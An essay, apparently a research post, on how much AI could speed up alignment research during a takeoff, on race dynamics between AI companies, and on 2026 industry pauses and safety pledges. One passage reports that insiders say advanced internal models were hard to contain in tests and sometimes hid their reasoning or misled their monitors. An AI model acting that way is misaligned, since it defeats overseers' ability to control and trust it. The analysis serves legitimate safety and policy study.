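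A leader that stops training gives up this growth in efficiency. If the trend continued, a leader that kept training could do as much experimental work in six months as experts could do in 30. If it stopped training and stayed at Opus 5.5's efficiency of 2.3, it would do 14 months' worth. This supports Greenblatt and Larsen's decision to pause late.

Models have become much quicker at matching an expert, but they are pulling ahead of the experts' best results no faster than before. Their scores relative to the experts at the end of the full 40 hours have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. The gain in speed would be enough for a plan that needs a lot of ordinary research in a short time, but it is less reassuring if alignment needs an idea that no expert has had.

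Jaffe and Sherburn found no wholly new component in 540 of the models' submissions or in about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts. The experts' submissions had none either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to invent one.

The tasks also give researchers a clear score, which real problems often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts. Opus 4.5's efficiency fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts had been able to see their scores.

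The models also did too little to rule out chance results. The best experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. An alignment programme run this way could accept a method that did well only by chance.

### How fast the takeoff might be

The evidence from Anthropic and TasteVal is compatible with very different takeoffs. Suppose progress now runs at twice its old speed, and its speed doubles again after every two years' worth of progress at the old rate. The next doubling takes twelve months, the one after that takes six, the one after that takes three, and all the later doublings together take another three. But if ideas get harder to find and each doubling needs twice as much progress as the last, every doubling takes twelve months. The first year is the same in both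 cases, so developers wouldn't learn which one they were in until well into the second year.

Cotra's simple extrapolation, in which the acceleration keeps compounding, reaches superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also says that on a naive extrapolation, AI could fully automate its own improvement in less than a year. He quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation of Anthropic's data has Claude leading internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly coming close to full automation by the end of the year. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks.

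Some forecasters had expected a much smaller speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. In early 2025, Greenblatt's median guess was that after full automation, progress would be 20 times faster for a few months or years. At that speed, ten years of progress would take six months. But he thought there was about a one in four chance that progress would be barely faster than before, mainly because the supply of chips might limit experiments.

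Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into two existing models of takeoff. The first is the AI Futures Project's model, with the values Kokotajlo preferred in August 2026. In 51 percent of its simulations, improvements in research judgement alone were enough to make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. With TasteVal's trend, that share rose to 88 percent, and the median arrival of superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. This assumes that AI is improving just as fast at the parts of research that TasteVal doesn't measure, such as deciding which problems are worth solving.

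The second model, by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, is less favourable to a fast takeoff. For AI research to keep accelerating by itself, each point that AI systems gain on Epoch AI's index has to increase research effort by more than 0.154 on the model's scale. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the real effect at about 0.09, so the acceleration would not sustain itself. Choosing experiments better adds a second effect, which Jaffe and Sherburn put at up to 0.151 per point. With both effects, the acceleration sustains itself for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible.

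But that result requires a fully automated laboratory. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the loop sustains itself in only the upper half of the plausible range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending. A developer that keeps people closely involved in capability research may therefore get a slower takeoff as well as better oversight. This lengthens the window only if its rivals do the same, because a fully automated rival could still build the dangerous successor.

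### Alignment problems that have a score

In the study by Chen and colleagues, automated researchers reduced ten alignment failures, all measurable with public benchmarks, in small open models. For each failure, the AIs proposed training data and methods and tried to improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once without making the model much less capable.

The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the AIs hadn't trained for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is better evidence than a higher score on the original tests, because a method that only taught the model to pass those tests would probably have failed elsewhere.

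The AIs' methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. Giving the AIs human ideas to start from didn't improve their results, so this kind of work may already need people only to choose the failure and the tests. If so, a leader could run many such projects at once without waiting for staff to suggest the next experiment.

The results are weaker evidence on whether the methods would last through a takeoff. Lermen estimates that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, currently doubles every 3.7 months. At that rate, if a model 4.7 times as large needs 4.7 times as much computing power to train, the increase takes about eight months. A developer might need to test and replace its methods once or twice in a twelve-month climb, but in a one-month climb its models might outgrow the tested range within days. The small models were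 also not known to be scheming, and the researchers already knew which failures to look for.

### Judging research proposals

Much of safety research has no such benchmark. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two research proposals is better. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety experiments and asked experienced researchers to score them. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs that the researchers felt strongly confident in comparing.

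They estimate that another human researcher would agree with 77 percent of the final labels. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With only 92 pairs, chance could move that score by about ten points either way, so even Fable 5 may have been little better than guessing.

TASTE measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposals are best. TasteVal instead measures judgement against the results of running the experiments, and the best model beats the experts on it. A model could in principle disagree with researchers because its judgement is better. But people would have no quick way to tell this from worse judgement, and a developer with a few months can't run every proposal to completion to find out.

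Poor judgement could lead a model to discard the best proposal. Suppose it has to choose among eight proposals through a three-round knockout. If it makes the right choice in each comparison 60 percent of the time, the best proposal has a 22 percent chance of winning, compared with 12.5 percent if the model picked at random. At 77 percent accuracy, the chance is 46 percent.

With thousands of virtual researchers, the leader could try all eight proposals at once. This would make up for poor judgement if the finished work had a clear score, as in the study by Chen and colleagues. It would help much less with a question such as whether a model's good behaviour will continue once it can take over, because somebody would still have to judge which of the eight long answers was right.

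### The speed-up a plan can assume

The earlier six-month example used a single speed-up, s, of 30 for all alignment research. The evidence supports using at least two values, one for work that has a score and a much lower one for work that people have to judge. If h is the share of the work that is hard to judge, s₁ the speed-up for measurable work and s₂ the speed-up for the rest, the overall speed-up is

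s = 1 / ((1 − h)/s₁ + h/s₂)

Nobody has measured s₂. The table sets it at 2, which may be generous given the TASTE results.

| Share that is hard to judge | Measurable work 10 times as fast | 30 times as fast | 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.1 | 12.5 | 16.9 |
| 25% | 5.0 | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

So if AI does measurable work 30 times as fast, a plan that assumes the same speed-up for all the work overstates the overall speed-up by a factor of at least two, even if only a tenth of the work is hard to judge. If half of the work is hard to judge, the overall speed-up is less than 4-fold.

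Suppose a leader stops at the start of an evenly paced climb and has to finish the ten-year research programme from that example, including a month of testing. In the twelve-month climb, it has nine months for both, so it needs an overall research speed-up of 15. If a tenth of the research is hard to judge, that tenth takes six months, and AI has to do the other nine tenths 54 times as fast as people. In the one-month climb, the leader has three and a half months and needs an overall speed-up of 48. No increase in s₁ would be enough, because the hard-to-judge tenth would still take six months.

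Better judgement would help more than faster experiments. If a quarter of the work is hard to judge and AI does the rest 30 times as fast as people, raising the 30 to 100 increases the overall speed-up only from 6.7 to 7.5. Raising s₂, the speed-up on the hard-to-judge work, from 2 to 5 instead doubles the overall speed-up to 13.3. A developer could try to raise s₂ by training models to judge research better or by letting them work without human checks, but only the training can be done before the developer trusts the AIs.

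## Whether competing companies would spend their lead on safety

A lead gives a company a long research window only if the company is willing to slow down while its rivals catch up. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman used game theory to work out how much safety competing teams would give up to build the first powerful AI.

### How a lead turns into safety in the race model

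In their model, each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each losing team, where e is the losing teams' enmity towards the winner. If e is 0, they don't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

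Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and e is 0.5. The leader can then choose a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it an average payoff of just under 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it gets 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so it has no reason to race. But if the leader chose 0.7, the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.4, which is better than the 0.35 it would get by losing. For a lead of Δ, the leader's safety level is

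s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. The leader in this model does spend its lead on safety. If enmity is complete, it can spend only the lead it has, and a lead of 0.3 leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. With less enmity it can be more careful than that, because the follower could overtake it but would rather not take the risk.

To compare different races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and μ. A higher μ means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

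| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three teams, e = 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Three teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |

When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, additional teams increase the danger because the best two are usually closer together. This knowledge is dangerous because teams can see when a race is close enough for cutting corners to decide it. Additional teams increase the danger except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

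Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are only weeks apart, and public benchmarks let each see how close the others are. In the model, races like this are among the more dangerous. But the model is much simpler than the companies' situation. Each team chooses its safety level once and the race ends when the first AI is built, whereas a real company can race now and slow down later. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest ways to reduce the danger, such as merging teams, building trust and agreeing on safety levels that no team would choose alone.

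### Where companies put their researchers

Critics of automated alignment research doubt that companies will use human-level AI for it, because these companies already employ many human researchers and most of them work on capabilities. If it made sense to put most human-level AIs on alignment, the critics argue, it would make sense to put most human researchers on it now. They expect the leading company to keep saying, until its AI can kill everyone, that it has to continue because its closest rival is only a few months behind.

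A company could answer that its present models aren't dangerous enough to justify the change. Clymer's plan for Magma depends on this distinction between present and later models, since Magma races first and reconsiders later. The critics reply that a company planning to put safety first at the critical moment could make that plan more believable by giving safety more resources today.

A small share of a company's research effort might also be enough. If 5 percent goes to alignment both before and after automation, alignment and capability research could speed up together. Of the 46,000 virtual researchers in the corrected version of Finnveden's estimate, 2,300 would work on alignment, but the other 43,700 would be bringing the dangerous successor closer. If AI also speeds up capability research more than alignment research, as Greenblatt and Lermen expect, alignment would fall further behind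 even if its share stayed constant.

OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team is a fairly direct test of the critics' prediction. The company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, so the promised amount would have become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If the total doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 2.5 percent of the total by the fourth year.

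Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Fortune then reported, citing about six people familiar with the team, that the team had never come close to receiving a fifth of the compute and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

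This was one team at one company, and the models of 2024 were not about to take over the world. OpenAI might behave differently if its models were. Still, by these accounts, OpenAI was breaking a public, numerical promise within ten months of making it, and nobody outside the company could force it to give the team the chips.

The most recent figures, from Anthropic, are more encouraging, but they cover staff rather than chips. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 the company moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. That move has no end date. In late November, Anthropic was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. An alignment programme run by AIs would depend more on how many chips these people get, and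 Leike's complaint was about chips.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out levels of capability and the protections each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy used to commit the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

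Anthropic removed this commitment on February 24, 2026, less than nine months before it said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused and the others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world might be less safe. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

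This is a good argument against an open-ended pause by a company that is level with its rivals. It is weaker for a company that is six months ahead, because that company could pause for most of that time before a rival took the lead. The February policy seems to have allowed for this. TIME reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. That is close to a promise to spend a lead on safety, but Anthropic's own leaders decide whether the two conditions hold. In a race as close as the one in late 2026, it would also be hard to determine whether Anthropic was ahead.

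Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. Anthropic also replaced the policy about once a month that spring, listing further versions from April 2, April 29 and May 26. Frequent revision lets a company correct its mistakes, but a plan that needs a five-month halt requires a rule that stays in force for all five months, even when a competitor is about to overtake the company.

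### Models that stay inside the company

By November 2026, some of the pressure to slow down was coming from the companies' own staff. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed anyone could safely release the companies' strongest internal models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). In tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or misled the people monitoring them about it.

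Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profits before safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

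Anthropic's last point matters for both plans because a company that holds back a release hasn't necessarily spent any of its lead. It can use the unreleased model to speed up its own capability research, with chips that would otherwise have served customers. Rivals also can't train on the answers of a model they can't use. The company might extend its lead while bringing the dangerous successor closer. Fewer releases would show that it was creating a research window only if it also slowed the training of new models or moved its strongest AIs to safety work.

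OpenAI's promise concerned releases. Anthropic also mentioned a delay in training, and six days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the details.

### A delay of six weeks

Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The company moved the start from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Nolan reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

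Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The autumn's public rankings support him, since a company could lose first place in less than six weeks. But six weeks is only a little more than a quarter of the five months that either plan in the earlier example would take.

The delay may also have set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. One reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would now use the time and chips for the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if the pause were a cover for racing. A third thought that safety problems had delayed OpenAI about as long that autumn, in which case Anthropic gave up little of its position. Outside evaluators working inside the company could check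 how it uses the time, and Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun to work with some.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make future models more capable (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei wants lawmakers to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days for a significantly more powerful model.

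A rule like this matters more as takeoff gets faster. If each generation of models takes ten weeks and the research for the next one needs the newest model, a 14-day wait makes a generation 20 percent longer, and a wait of 60 to 90 days roughly doubles its length. If each generation takes only two weeks, the 14-day wait doubles its length, and the longer waits make it five to seven times as long. The effect is smaller if older models can do much of the research in the meantime. As Lotz describes it, the rule covers only capability research, so Anthropic could use the new model for safety work right away. At a tenfold speed-up, it could do about 20 weeks' worth of safety research in 14 days.

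### Shareholders

Anthropic announced the delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut on November 19. Its share sale raised $81 billion, the most on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the news, which suggests that having public shareholders may not make a company less able to slow down.

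So investors didn't punish a short delay, though one morning's trading can't show why. Some buyers may have thought that better security would protect the business, or that regulation would slow Anthropic's rivals too. Rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption had also circulated that weekend. A six-month halt would be a much harder test, because customers could buy better models from competitors for most of that time.

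*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), written two months before the share sale, points out that Anthropic was then winning the race and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. People who bought shares with that market in mind have good reason to object to a long halt. Karpf's note on the same article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Amodei was very worried about AI but not enough to delay the sale. Karpf concludes that the public can't rely on the industry to restrain itself.

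Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. For example, it spent five months offering Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

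### Slowing down together

Each company would lose less by slowing down if the others slowed down at the same time. In July 2026, staff at the leading companies published a letter in which they said the world lacks the tools to "deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Fortune (2026) reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. Within the month, the letter had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed it.

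In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with an employee's access. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei thought that even one or two more years before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment. Anthropic's own lead would give it far less time than that.

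Karpf reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favorably. In November, Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits. Stanciuc (2026) says in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki suggested perplexity as the shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so companies could in principle use it to compare models regardless of what products they sell.

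American competition law may forbid AI companies from agreeing to hold back their products. When competitors make such agreements, customers usually pay more or get less, and courts treat many of them as illegal. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of an investigation could discourage companies even from cooperation that clearly benefits the public, such as joint safety tests. After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned in June 2026 that antitrust law might prevent one.

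Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said that safety work didn't have to wait for one. On September 18, subscribers to chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI sued the four companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was itself an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

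Altman was right about much of the work, because a company needs nobody's permission to delay its own training, publish its safety methods or move its staff. The waiver matters for getting a competitor to promise that it will stop too, which would let a company delay without falling behind. If the lawsuit succeeds, it could also discourage companies from announcing unilateral delays in the hope that others will follow.

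Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies legally allowed to discuss how fast to improve their products could use the same meetings to protect their profits. A government could reduce this danger by attending the talks or by setting the limits itself. If it set the limits, it could also cover companies that would never join voluntarily.

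### Rivals who don't want to slow down

Holden Karnofsky, who created the Magma scenario, thinks people exaggerate how much the companies want an agreement. In 80,000 Hours' July 2025 interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he "emphatically" rejects the common view that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer to go slowly together but each company races because the others might. He says too many of the people building AI don't believe in the risks or don't mind taking them.

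Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic withdrew, its competitors would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and could hire more easily. He thinks that even if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly. He told Wiblin that he isn't neutral. He works at Anthropic and is married to its president and co-founder.

His argument removes one source of safety from the race model, the follower's fear of causing a disaster. In the two-team example, that fear meant the leader could reach a safety level of 0.6. A follower who sees no danger would drop all precautions and win unless the leader cut its safety level to just under 0.3. Against such a rival, the leader can spend only its existing lead on safety, however friendly the two teams are.

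A reader of Amodei's announcement roughly quantified the case for staying in the race. The reader assumed that AI turns out well 80 percent of the time if a careful company builds it quickly, and 60 percent of the time if anyone else does. If the careful company has a one in three chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is about 67 percent with it in the race and 60 percent without it. It should stay unless its presence makes everyone hurry so much that everyone's chance of a good outcome falls by about seven percentage points or more.

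Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic makes its competitors hurry. Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. Amodei says this works best when the company is in the lead, and he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that competitors then copy Anthropic's racing as well as its careful practices, and that Anthropic could set the same example while behind the leader. He also thinks the industry's best practices are badly inadequate.

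The events of 2026 are some evidence against Karnofsky's view. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have spoken in favor of slowing down, and hundreds of their employees have signed a letter about it, so the prisoner's dilemma may describe the leading American companies better than it did in 2025. But supporting a limit that doesn't exist yet requires no sacrifice, and he may still be right about Chinese companies, open-weight developers and the investors who would fund the next competitor.

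Karnofsky puts more hope in safety measures that are cheap enough for a competitor to adopt. He compares them to the campaigns for cage-free eggs that he helped fund. A few protesters could often get a company to promise better treatment for hens because the change cost it little. He estimates that companies kept about half of these promises, perhaps more. He hopes that AI companies will likewise copy better monitoring, stronger protection against misuse, or ways to stop anyone from giving a model a secret loyalty.

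A safety measure that slows a company by 5 percent delays it by about nine days over six months, so even a company that leads by only weeks could adopt it and stay ahead. Safety promises can also be useful when only some companies keep them. Each company that keeps a promise to improve conditions for hens helps some hens, and each company that monitors its AIs makes some disasters less likely. Karnofsky thinks several careful companies could use their AIs to find and counter rogue ones, and that the side with 90 percent of the resources usually wins.

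A halt, however, always requires a large sacrifice, and one reckless company that keeps going can end the time for safety work for everyone. Measures that require little sacrifice therefore suit the version of automated alignment research in which the company keeps developing AI. Karnofsky thinks that a few months with human-level AI could provide "millions of person-years" of work on safety. The company would still have to give that work enough chips, which OpenAI failed to do for Leike's team.

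### Who can enforce the promises

Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The company also chose the six-week delay, the 14-day wait and the transfer of staff itself, and it can reverse those decisions. It could also go back on Amodei's statement in his November essay that Anthropic "would stop" if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. OpenAI likewise set its new safety requirements itself.

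Embedded evaluators make a broken promise easier to notice. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. Karpf objects that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish banks, whereas an evaluator like METR can't punish Anthropic. An evaluator could still warn the public or the company's staff. That might be enough to stop a company that depends on its reputation for safety from breaking its promise, but it would have less effect on other companies.

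Some laws do bind the companies. GovAI notes that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all built on voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's. SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them for breaking it. But it doesn't require anyone to use a lead for safety research. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so the law wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

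Amodei's proposed legislation would go further. Ortutay quotes him as wanting to block "the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security also improve. Because the rule would apply to competitors too, a company could obey it without falling behind a domestic rival.

The US government has already made companies hold back models they wanted to sell. In mid-2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Fortune reports that the administration did this with few rules and little transparency. The restrictions covered access to finished models, so both companies could keep training the next ones.
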